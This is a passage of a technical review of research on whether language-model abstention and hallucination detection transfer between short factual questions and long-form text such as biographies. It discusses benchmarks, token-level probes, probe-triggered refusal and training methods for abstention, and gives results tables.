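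| Model | Invented terms: meaning | Invented terms: date | Invented terms: place | Invented entities: meaning | Invented entities: date | Invented entities: place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 1% | 4% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 5% | 13% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 2% | 16% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

All three models invented answers about terms most often when asked for a meaning. Jung and Gonen suggest that this question allows a wider range of plausible answers than a question about a date or place. A model can also build a definition from the words in a term, but can infer little from them about when the term originated. The pattern is less consistent for entities, and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented meanings slightly less often than dates or places. So asking a more open-ended question about the same name does not always lead to more invention.

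Models also often acknowledged that something did not exist when asked directly, but answered as if it did when asked about its properties. On average, the six models tested on the full benchmark invented answers to 16.2% of questions about existence and 33.4% of questions about meaning. The Polish models that Brzezinka tested had a similar gap between recognizing names and abstaining. A single recognition signal could be involved in both kinds of question if one kind pushes the model more strongly towards answering.

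The form of the reply can matter as much as the question. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked GPT-5.5 how people had responded to a social media post when the replies were missing. The model invented a reaction in 2% of prose answers but in every answer that had to fill in required data fields. The experiment doesn't test entity recognition, because the information was missing from the prompt, not from the model's memory.

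None of these 2026 benchmarks reports abstention for the same models and the same names in both short answers and paragraphs. A good starting point would be to use Jung and Gonen's invented entities and add a request for a paragraph to the existing questions. The scoring would have to cover each claim as well as the whole reply, because a refusal can also contain false statements. When Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies that counted as abstentions, 11 contained false or invented information about related subjects.

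## Probes carried from short answers to long text

Paired benchmarks compare what a model writes in each format, so they can't show whether its internal signals change too. To find out, researchers can train a probe on replies of one length and test it on replies of the other. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues did this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), using probes that score each token as the model writes it. Probes trained on long replies did almost as well on short answers as probes trained on short answers. When tested on long replies, probes trained on short answers trailed those trained on long replies by about twice as much.

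### Labelling a long reply

The prompts came from LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for detailed factual replies, and from LongFact++, a new set about ten times larger that includes requests for biographies, academic references and information about court cases. Obeso and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to mark and check the names, dates, numbers and citations in each reply. They counted a marked span as hallucinated unless Claude labelled it as supported. A real name could fail the check if it was wrong in its sentence.

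A person who independently checked 50 spans agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. The researchers also tested Claude by planting 904 errors in 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of the errors but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged spans.

Claude never marked the planted errors it missed. Only marked spans receive a score, so similar misses in real replies would not affect a probe's AUC, but false alarms do. Suppose that 30 of 100 marked spans are false, and that Claude labels those 30 and 11 of the 70 true spans as false. A probe that detected falsehood perfectly would rank the 11 mislabelled spans no higher than the other true spans, so its AUC would be only about 0.87. An AUC near that level may therefore reflect errors in the labels as much as errors by the probe.

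The data also contain little abstention. The researchers removed biographies that the model had refused to write, and they chose famous court cases because models often refused to discuss obscure ones. The probes therefore learn to tell which of a model's statements are true, which is a different task from predicting whether it will decline to answer.

### Scoring one sentence

The basic probe is linear. It turns the activation $h_i$ at token $i$ into a score between 0 and 1, and a span $s$ takes the highest score among its tokens:

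$$p_i = \sigma(w^{\top}h_i + b) \qquad p_s = \max_{i \in s} p_i$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take the sentence "Michael Jordan was born in Brooklyn on March 12, 1963". The place and the year are right, but his birthday is February 17. With invented scores, the probe might give:

| Span | Token scores | Span score | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
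| Brooklyn | "Brook" 0.06, "lyn" 0.11 | 0.11 | supported |
| March 12, 1963 | "March" 0.48, "12" 0.83, comma 0.20, "1963" 0.09 | 0.83 | hallucinated |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe flags the date because it uses the highest token score. Averaging over the date's four tokens would give 0.40 and miss the error, because only part of the date is wrong. Training starts by fitting every token in a span and gradually shifts to fitting only the highest score.

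In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe reads layer 30 of 32, at tokens the model has already written. The recognition latents in Gemma 2 are in the middle layers, and researchers measured them at the name in the prompt. A probe on such a late layer can also pick up how uncertain the model was about the word it chose, or how well that word fits the preceding text. A high AUC on paragraph-length text is therefore not evidence that the recognition signal lasts through the paragraph.

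The text of an answer seems to add information beyond what the prompt provides. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) reports that probes on the prompt alone work best when the answer is short and constrained, while methods that also use the answer keep a clear advantage on long, multi-step tasks. In *DRIFT* (2026), a detector's AUC on multi-step exam questions rose by 4.9 points as the share of the answer it was given grew from 5% to 100%. Some of that rise may be because the detector was trained on complete answers.

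### Results in both formats

The main probes were trained on a mixture of long replies and trivia answers. Some also used adapters, small sets of added weights that change the model's activations to make hallucinations easier to detect. The table compares the probes' AUCs with those of token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

| Test | Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
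|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long) | token entropy | 0.742 | 0.712 |
| | linear probe | 0.854 | 0.867 |
| | probe with adapters | 0.894 | 0.905 |
| TriviaQA (short) | token entropy | 0.938 | 0.842 |
| | linear probe | 0.918 | 0.948 |
| | probe with adapters | 0.965 | 0.983 |

Obeso and colleagues made the trivia test easier by asking each question five times and keeping only those that the model always got right or always got wrong, which removes the borderline cases. In the 8B model, entropy did better than the linear probe on these questions but much worse on long text. When asked whether a sentence they had written contained a hallucination, the models reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long text. As in the steering experiments, a model's output does not necessarily reflect information that a probe can detect.

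Good overall scores may also hide poor performance on some kinds of error. The researchers warn that a false statement can link two real entities, so there is no invented name to detect. They did not test separately for errors that look like correct recall, such as giving "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace.

### Training on one format at a time

Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B on either LongFact replies or trivia answers, using training sets of several sizes and three random seeds for each. They then tested every probe on both formats.

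On trivia, the probes trained on long text scored less than 0.05 AUC below those trained on trivia. On long text, the probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 AUC below those trained on long text. They improved with more trivia examples, but the gap remained at every training size.

The comparison by size may favour long text. If each training example is a whole reply, as in the main experiments, a long one supplies many labelled spans and a trivia answer supplies one. The formats also differ in subject matter, and the later work of Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, suggests that this could matter a great deal. They trained probes on seven short benchmarks and tested them on individual claims from long replies. For comparison, they trained other probes on 256 claims from biographies, then tested these on new biography claims and on eight other sets, most of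 them about subjects such as cities, films and inventions. These are the AUCs for Qwen-3-8B:

| Signal | Training data | Biographies | Mean of eight other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | short benchmarks | 0.549 | 0.577 |
| Activation at the last token | biography claims | 0.782 | 0.620 |
| Variation in activations across layers | short benchmarks | 0.673 | 0.681 |
| Variation in activations across layers | biography claims | 0.714 | 0.641 |
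| Token entropy | none | 0.669 | 0.682 |

When trained on biographies, probes on the last token's activation led by 23 points on new biography claims but by only 4 points on the other long replies. In Gemma 3 12B the lead shrank from 18 points to less than 1, and in Llama 3.1 8B from 11 points to about 1. So most of what those probes gained was specific to the biography data. The labelling of the claims may explain part of the drop, since the judge had reference texts only for the original biographies.

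The LongFact probes seem to generalize more broadly, perhaps because they were trained on many subjects. The linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.856 on medical questions, which were absent from its training data, almost exactly matching its LongFact score. Its training data included trivia, but trivia alone probably doesn't explain that result.

Srey and colleagues also show that the choice of measurement affects transfer. In Qwen, a probe trained on short answers did much better on long text when it used the variation across layers instead of the raw activation. That probe still only matched token entropy, which needs no training, and the ranking of methods changed from model to model. They did not test transfer from long text to short answers, so the evidence for an asymmetry between the two directions comes from one experiment with one model.

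### What could make the transfer lopsided

It is tempting to conclude that long replies involve a signal that short answers lack. But the same asymmetry can arise from a single signal with different noise. Suppose that a probe combines two measurements, both of which are higher for false claims. If the noise is normal and independent, the AUC is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_k w_k \delta_k}{\sqrt{2\sum_k w_k^2 \sigma_k^2}}\right)$$

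where $w_k$ is the weight on measurement $k$, $\delta_k$ is the average difference between false and true claims, $\sigma_k$ is the noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best weights are proportional to $\delta_k/\sigma_k^2$.

Let both differences be 1.4 in both formats. In short answers, both measurements have a noise of 1. In long text, the noise of the second rises to 2.5, perhaps because it also responds to the surrounding sentences. These numbers are chosen to resemble the real results:

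| Probe | Weights | AUC on short answers | AUC on long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on short answers | 1 and 1 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Trained on long text | 1 and 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The long-trained probe gives less weight to the noisy measurement, which lowers its score on short answers by 0.05. The short-trained probe weights the measurements equally, which lowers its score on long text by 0.09. Training it on more short answers would not help, because equal weights are best for short answers. Noise in the test labels is a weaker explanation for the loss on long text, because both probes are tested there on the same labels.

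A second possibility is that the signals partly differ. A false citation in a long reply may stand out because it clashes with an earlier sentence, and a probe trained on one-word answers could not have learned to detect that. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes trained and tested on the same dataset could still predict correctness, even where probes trained on other datasets failed. They infer that the information remains but its relationship to the activations changes. This could happen because the signals differ, but it could also happen as in the example above, where the best weights change while the signal stays the same. Their long outputs were mostly summaries, in which errors usually concern the source document, so the result is only indirect evidence about recalled facts.

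The gap could also come from what the researchers labelled and where they applied the probes. The trivia labels come from comparing the model's answer with a known correct one, on questions the model answers consistently. The long-text labels depend on what Claude could find online, so an obscure but true detail counts as hallucinated if Claude found no support for it. Only a probe trained on long text can learn this pattern in the labels.

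In other experiments, transfer depended on position and layer. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) describes probes that transferred well from single statements to short chats ending in a lie, but very poorly to longer chats in which the lie came earlier. Adding the same closing phrase to every chat improved transfer. The token-level probes avoid most of this problem because they read each span where it occurs. However, they sit near the last layer, and Stacey and colleagues found that middle-layer probes transfer better. In their tests on short outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, leaving the test dataset out of training lowered the score of a middle-layer probe from 0.63 to 0.46 and that of a last-layer probe from 0.54 to 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

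An experiment with paired questions, like those in SLAQ or UNCLE, could separate these explanations. Researchers would ask for the same facts in both formats, use equal numbers of labelled facts, label them by the same rule, and read the activation at the same word of each answer. If the gap disappeared, differences in the data, labels or reading position would be the likely cause.

If the gap remained, they could keep the difference $\delta_{\text{short}}$ between false and true short answers, but adjust the probe to the variation in long text:

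$$w = \Sigma_{\text{long}}^{-1}\,\delta_{\text{short}}$$

Here $\Sigma_{\text{long}}$ describes how activations vary across long replies, and measuring it requires no labels. In the two-measurement example, this adjustment would raise the short-trained probe's score on long text from 0.77 to 0.86. A similar recovery in a real model would suggest that short and long replies share one signal but differ in noise. If the adjusted probe still scored well below one trained on long text, long replies would probably contain signs of error that short answers don't.

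### Stopping when the probe fires

A system can also use a probe to force abstention, even if the model would have answered. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of hard questions with short factual answers. Whenever any token scored above the cut-off, the system stopped the model and replaced its answer with "I don't know". The probes had adapters, trained with a penalty that kept the model's ordinary output nearly unchanged. With a cut-off of 0.5, the published rates imply these numbers of answers per 100 questions:

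| Model | Correct: without probe → with probe | Wrong: without probe → with probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2 → 9.6 | 54.9 → 9.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.5 → 2.9 | 24.0 → 4.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 → 2.1 | 54.4 → 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 9.9 |

The probe removed at least 80% of the wrong answers from every model, but it also removed between 46% and 71% of the correct ones. The researchers consider that too large a loss for practical use.

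The same rule would work much worse on a paragraph. Suppose the probe wrongly flags 10% of supported spans, and an accurate biography contains 20 supported spans. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, so the system would stop most such biographies. In long replies, the system needs to act on only the doubtful claim.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built such a system for Gemma 3 12B, using the LongFact++ prompts. One probe finds the claims in a reply and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it, and the system inserts the result into the text. After the researchers also trained the model to make better retractions and corrections, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%.

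Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from having the retractions and corrections in the text as the model continued writing, 13 from fixing the flagged claims, and 10 from the trained model hallucinating less to begin with. An early retraction therefore seems to make later claims more accurate, an effect that can't be measured with a one-fact test. Without the extra training, the same monitoring and insertions still reduced hallucinations by about 31%.

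Obeso and colleagues noticed a few examples where training a probe also made the model express more doubt, when the adapters had only a weak penalty for changing the model's output. Llama 3.3 70B named the wrong referee for a football match but added that it could not confirm the name. Llama 3.1 8B cited a study on collagen and arthritis, then said in its reference list that it could not find the study. This side effect is surprising because the probe's labels mark which spans are false and don't train the model to express doubt.

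The added doubt appeared only when the probe read the last layer. The model computes its next word directly from that layer, so adapters that make a false claim stand out there may also change what the model writes next. The evidence is anecdotal, because the researchers did not count how often the doubted claims were false. Weakly constrained adapters can also make the model less accurate. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe at the usual layer with the same weak penalty lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, from 70.9% to 67.4%.

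## Training experiments: from short questions to paragraphs

If one recognition signal controls abstention in both formats, a model that learns to decline short questions about unfamiliar people should also start declining to write their biographies. Researchers could test this by training a model to abstain on short questions only, then counting the refusals, hedges and false claims in its biographies. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) came close to this experiment in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, but they also rewarded accuracy in long replies, so their results can't isolate the effect of training on short questions.

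### Rewards for short and long replies

The experiments trained Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The short questions came from TriviaQA and from sets of maths problems, a quarter of which had no answer. A right answer scored 1, a refusal 0.1, a wrong answer 0 and an unreadable one −0.2. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right therefore has an expected score of $p$, so refusing scores higher on average only when $p$ is below 10%.

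For long replies, the score was

$$r = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}}$$

where $f_{\text{claim}}$ is 1 if a judge model finds support for every claim and 0 otherwise. The other two terms penalize garbled text and replies with little information. The table shows results for the version in which the judge checked a summary of the model's reasoning.

| Test | MiMo-7B: before → after | Qwen3-4B: before → after |
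|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: right answers | 36.5% → 45.9% | 33.7% → 45.4% |
| TriviaQA: wrong answers | 61.5% → 27.9% | 65.9% → 28.9% |
| SimpleQA: wrong answers | 51.1% → 14.2% | 70.6% → 13.0% |
| Biographies: correct claims | 19.1% → 27.2% | 28.7% → 75.7% |
| Biographies: claims per reply | 19.7 → 11.3 | 16.6 → 8.0 |
| LongFact: correct claims | 84.7% → 91.2% | 89.9% → 97.3% |

The researchers read the replies themselves and found that the trained Qwen model refused about 30% of biography requests, and MiMo about 20%. They conclude that caution learned on short questions generalized to long replies.

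The long-form reward could also have taught the models to refuse. Under the judge's instructions, disclaimers need no supporting evidence, so a bare refusal contains nothing unsupported. Even with the full penalty for low information, a refusal would score 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while a biography with one false claim would score 0 at best. However, the researchers built these long questions from trivia that MiMo had answered correctly in some of eight attempts, so the model usually knew something relevant and may seldom have refused. Repeating the training without the long replies would show whether the long-form reward had this effect.

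The share of biographies with no errors also overstates the improvement, because Wang and colleagues count a refusal as correct. For Qwen, this share rose from 5% to 44%. If 30 of every 100 replies were refusals, about 14 of the other 70 were biographies without errors. That is 20%, still four times the original rate.

Another of their experiments suggests that the refusals depend on the form of the prompt. Half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The questions were still unanswerable, so the model had apparently tied refusing to the instruction. It could therefore fail to refuse when asked for a paragraph. However, the test concerned unanswerable questions in general, rather than unfamiliar names.

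Wang and colleagues did not measure recognition signals inside either model, so it is unclear whether training changed those signals or only made refusals more likely. On TriviaQA, MiMo's wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, while most of the increase in its right answers came later. The model may have learned so quickly because it was reusing a signal it already had, but it could also have learned a simple habit of refusing just as quickly.

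### What a model falls back on

An earlier theory gives a reason why abstention might not carry over. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, consider fine-tuning examples that require facts the model never learned in its original training. The model can't work out the right replies to these, but it can still reduce its training error by learning what such replies usually look like. The best reply to give to all of them, regardless of the question, is

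$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L\big(P(y), s_i\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $x_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is its training target and $L$ is the loss. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" and predict that the model will fall back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model's blind guess matches the mix of replies in the unfamiliar examples. If $n_y$ of the $N$ unfamiliar examples have the reply $y$, the loss $-\sum_y n_y \log P(y)$ is lowest when $P(y) = n_y/N$. The model therefore learns to reply "I don't know" if every unfamiliar example has that reply, but if each one names a different film director, it learns to name a plausible director, which is a hallucination on a new unfamiliar question.

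They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B by changing only how training treated the unfamiliar examples:

- **Multiple choice.** When the training answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the model's guesses on new unfamiliar questions also became even. When those answers were half B and half C, its guesses moved towards half B and half C.
- **Trivia.** A model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions did so more often as new questions became less familiar. Another model saw the same number of "I don't know" replies attached to random questions, and its refusals did not vary with familiarity.
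- **Reinforcement learning.** A right answer scored 2 and a wrong one −3, so answering is worth $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$ on average. If abstaining also scores −3, any guess is better. If abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when $p$ is above 60%. As the theory predicts, models trained with the first rule guessed on unfamiliar questions, and those trained with the second abstained.

Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning for biographies and plot summaries, where answering only "I don't know" would leave out facts the model knows. The model gained 2 points for each true fact and lost 3 for each false one. A second model, the reward model, estimated these scores. They trained one version of the reward model on replies written by Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. Most of the unfamiliar examples then had low scores, so the reward model learned to give low scores to claims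 it couldn't check.

With this cautious reward model, 64% of the facts in biographies were true, compared with 53% with a standard reward model and 47% after ordinary fine-tuning. For plot summaries, the shares were 80%, 54% and 45%. The replies became vaguer when the subject was unfamiliar. For the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the ordinary model's summary included a made-up small yellow dog whose owner was called Jimmy, while the cautious model's summary described the show only as a series of short films featuring puppets.

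Kang and colleagues trained separate models for trivia, biographies and plots, so they did not test whether a fallback learned in one format appears in another. But their argument extends naturally to this case. A model can easily tell a trivia question from a request for a biography, so it can reduce its loss further by learning a separate fallback for each format $f$:

$$P_{\text{unf}}(y \mid f) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{\substack{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}} \\ f_i = f}} L\big(P(y), s_i\big)$$

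If all the training examples are short questions and none are paragraphs, this training does not determine what the model does when it writes paragraphs. The model may keep a fallback behavior it learned earlier, perhaps from detailed biographies of people it knew little about.

An alternative to the shared-mechanism hypothesis, then, is that both formats share the recognition signal but not the reply it leads to. Only this alternative predicts that steering Michael Jordan's name towards "unfamiliar" would make the model decline to name his sport but still invent a biography. It also suggests a different remedy, since adding a modest number of refused or cautious biographies to the training data might be enough, without any change to recognition.

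### Learning a form of request

A recent experiment shows that a model can learn how to respond to a form of request separately from learning the facts. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on invented countries and their capitals. One copy saw the facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw them as statements and in four other forms, including questions and commands. Both copies then learned the same new facts, written only as statements. The table shows how often each copy gave the correct new capital.

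| Prompt about a new fact | Trained on statements only | Trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Neither copy was trained on the last four prompts. The two copies learned the new facts equally well, but only the one trained earlier on several forms could produce them in the list format of the second row. This earlier training helped even when it didn't cover correct capitals. Averaged over the second and third prompts, accuracy was 94.4% after earlier training on currencies and 68.1% after earlier training on capitals matched to the wrong countries, compared with 1.2% after training on statements alone.

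In the copy trained only on statements, Jang and colleagues replaced the activation just before the answer to a list prompt with the activation from the matching statement. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Replacing the activation at the country's name instead had no effect. The failure therefore came from the model's activation just before the answer, not from its activation at the name.

This study tests recall, not abstention, and every prompt asks for a single fact. By analogy, a model could represent an unfamiliar name equally well in two formats but decline only in the format where it was trained to. If so, training on a few examples of declining to write paragraphs might teach it to decline paragraph requests about many new names. In the study, when only 5% of the facts also appeared in other request forms, accuracy on the list prompt for the remaining facts was already 38.1%.

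The wording just before the answer affected recall most, while adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the request did not change which forms worked. This could be a problem for abstention within a biography, because short-question training teaches a model to say "I don't know" right after a question, whereas a false birthplace follows words such as "He was born in". If abstention depends on nearby wording as much as recall does here, a model writing a biography may never reach a state in which it has learned to decline.

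### Training on what the model believes

Researchers can also teach abstention directly in long replies, using the model's activations to decide what to leave out. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) had three chat models write biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. The researchers split these texts into atomic claims and used a probe on a middle layer to estimate whether each claim was true. They removed the claims classified as false and merged the rest into a new training text. If no claims remained, the training text became a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" the person.

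For comparison, they made other training sets by checking claims against Wikipedia, by keeping random claims or by using the Wikipedia text itself. They kept the number of claims equal across these sets, because shorter replies tend to be more accurate. These are the results for biographies:

| Training data | Mistral 7B: correct claims | Mistral 7B: refusals | Llama 2 7B: correct claims | Llama 2 7B: refusals |
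|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 29.6% | 1.2% | 31.6% | 0.0% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 26.9% | 32.9% | 2.2% |
| Model's text, random claims | 53.4% | 28.5% | 42.2% | 5.6% |
| Model's text, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 27.6% | 60.5% | 9.1% |
| Model's text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 29.3% | 65.9% | 11.9% |

About half of Mistral's improvement also appears when the claims kept in the training text are chosen at random, so much of the improvement comes from writing less or refusing more. The other half depends on which claims are kept. Selecting claims with the probe worked best, even though only about 80% to 86% of the biography claims it kept were correct according to the Wikipedia check. Newman and colleagues suggest that training on true but unfamiliar facts encourages a model to make claims it can't support, which agrees with Kang and colleagues' theory. The probe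 also favored vaguer claims, such as "Raumer published books".

They then tested each model on the other two kinds of text. The table shows how often the probe-filtered models refused.

| Model | Trained on | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | biographies | 29.3% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| | plots | 44.5% | 32.2% | 0.7% |
| | medical terms | 3.1% | 0.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | biographies | 11.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
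| | plots | 44.6% | 7.4% | 0.4% |
| | medical terms | 32.4% | 14.7% | 17.5% |

Refusals carried over very unevenly, even between long formats. Mistral refused almost a third of plot requests after training on plots, but almost none after training on biographies. Yet plot training made it refuse more biography requests than biography training did. One recognition signal with a single cut-off for refusing would not easily produce this pattern, but a separate cut-off for each kind of request could.

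Accuracy carried over better than refusal did. After biography training, the share of correct claims in Mistral's plot summaries rose from 13.6% to 59.7%. The number of claims per summary stayed at about 10, so the gain can't have come from refusing more or writing less. The model's learned ability to choose claims therefore seems to depend less on the kind of text than its refusals do.

The same method helped less on short questions. When Newman and colleagues trained and tested models on TriviaQA, the probe-filtered version of Mistral was right 71.0% of the time when it answered, compared with 72.9% for the version checked against Wikipedia and 68.3% for the original. For Llama 2, the figures were 64.8%, 65.8% and 60.2%. The probe-filtered Llama 2 refused 61% of the questions, but its refusals were barely selective, since about 60% of its answers would have been right if it had refused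 at random and otherwise answered like the original.

These experiments test transfer between topics, not transfer from short questions to paragraphs. Newman and colleagues also used activations to choose the training data, but this doesn't show how training changed the recognition signal.

### Facts that the model knows by design

With real people, researchers can only estimate what a model knows. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, avoid this problem with invented people, because they can decide which facts the model learns. Their method, Prereq-Tune, trains two adapters in sequence. With $\theta_0$ for the base model's weights, the first adapter learns the facts and the second learns the task while the first stays fixed:

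$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{know}}} L\left(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}};\, D_{\text{know}}\right) \qquad \min_{\Delta_{\text{skill}}} L\left(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}};\, D_{\text{task}}\right)$$

Since the first adapter supplies every fact in the task data, training does not push the second to make facts up. The researchers then discard the first adapter and use $\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{skill}}$ to write about real people.

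They strengthen this effect by making several versions of the facts about each person. In one version, the model learns only Avery Linwood's birth year, and the correct biography mentions only that. In another, it learns only her birthplace, and the correct biography mentions only her birthplace. The request is the same in both versions, so the model can predict which facts to include only from what it has learned. In effect, this trains the model to omit facts it hasn't learned.

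Llama 3 8B trained with Prereq-Tune on invented people was more accurate about real people than after ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies, with 45.3% of its claims correct compared with 32.7%. Its replies were also shorter, averaging 16.0 claims instead of 20.8, but the advantage remained when the researchers compared models that wrote similar numbers of claims. Ordinary fine-tuning on the invented biographies, without the first adapter, lowered accuracy to 15.4%. Prereq-Tune made little difference on short questions, where accuracy was 47.9% compared with 46.4%.

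Liu and colleagues also tested the reinforcement learning method of Kang and colleagues. They report that the model in the original study wrote only 2.7 claims per reply. In their own test, where biographies had about 21 claims, the method's accuracy was 33.2%, almost the same as for ordinary fine-tuning. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from writing shorter replies. A short reply can be right for an unfamiliar subject, but the model abstains too broadly if it also leaves out facts it knows.

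In an extension of Prereq-Tune, the model learns to say "I don't know" when one version of the data omits the fact it needs. Another version includes the fact, so the spelling of the name can't tell the model whether to decline. Liu and colleagues tested this only on short questions, against a model trained to decline real questions it couldn't answer:

| Result | Trained on real questions | Prereq-Tune with abstention |
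|---|---|---|
| Known questions: answered correctly | 53.20% | 54.94% |
| Known questions: declined | 35.51% | 33.64% |
| Unknown questions: declined | 85.32% | 85.63% |

The improvements are small, but a model trained on invented people declined questions about real people just as often when it didn't know the answers. What it learned therefore also applied to names outside its training data.

This design could provide the missing test of whether abstention training on short questions carries over to paragraphs. Researchers could teach a model to say "I don't know" on short questions only, then ask it for a biography of the same invented person with and without the adapter that contains the facts. They could also measure the recognition signal at the name, which would be spelled the same in both cases. If the signal differed as expected but the model wrote a full biography either way, the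 failure would lie in the link between the signal and declining to answer.

### Current practice

Many methods for training abstention still use only short questions. The question prompt in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) asks for a single entity, named as concisely as possible. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) lists six recent reinforcement learning studies, including TruthRL and Abstain-R1, and describes their tasks as having missing premises or checkable answers. Short answers are popular partly because a program can score them easily.

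An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use a probe to choose the short questions. They train it to predict from the end of a question whether the model will answer correctly, then measure how far each new question's activation $x$ lies from the probe's boundary:

$$d(x) = \frac{\lvert w^{\top}x + b \rvert}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

An and colleagues kept the 25% of questions with the largest distances, where the probe's prediction is clearest, and trained the model to answer or decline accordingly. Qwen3-8B then declined 94.5% of questions about invented entities, compared with 78.2% after training on randomly chosen questions. Llama 3 8B declined about 98% with either method. Short-question training can therefore carry over to new kinds of names, but An and colleagues say they did not test long replies.

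*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) measures how well Llama 3.2 3B knows the answer to each training question by asking it five times. Training gives more weight to questions the model answers correctly more often. If all five answers are wrong, the training target is the correct answer followed by a marker that means "I don't know". On science questions, the trained model added the marker to only 3.7% of its correct answers, and 78.3% of the answers it marked were wrong. Because the marker follows an answer instead of replacing it, the method could in principle flag single claims in a biography, but the paper tests it on question-answering datasets.

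Developers of large models also rely on short questions. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes the training of a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters. For the abstention data, a language model turns public texts into questions with short answers. A separate check relabels a question as "I don't know" if the answer depends on an unnamed source or date, as with questions about the calories in a product or a current statistic. These labels depend on the question, not on whether the model knows the answer. The relabeled questions resemble those that activate the knowledge-boundary latent in Gemma more than they resemble questions about unfamiliar names.

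The rewards take the model's knowledge into account. On a question with a definite answer, a correct reply scores 1, an abstention 0.25 and a wrong reply 0, so abstaining gives a higher expected score if the chance of being right is below 25%. On a question labelled "I don't know", abstaining scores 1 and any answer scores 0. The K2 Team used these rewards for half of the 15,000 prompts that trained one specialist version of the largest model, then merged that version with specialists for other tasks. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, the score for avoiding false answers rose from 15.1 to 20.8 in the specialist and to 34.9 in the merged model, while accuracy stayed at about 24%. More than half of the gain appeared only after merging, so the abstention data can't explain all of it.

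The benchmarks for the finished models cover agent tasks, coding, science, long documents and short factual questions. None measures the accuracy of long replies that a model writes from memory, such as biographies.
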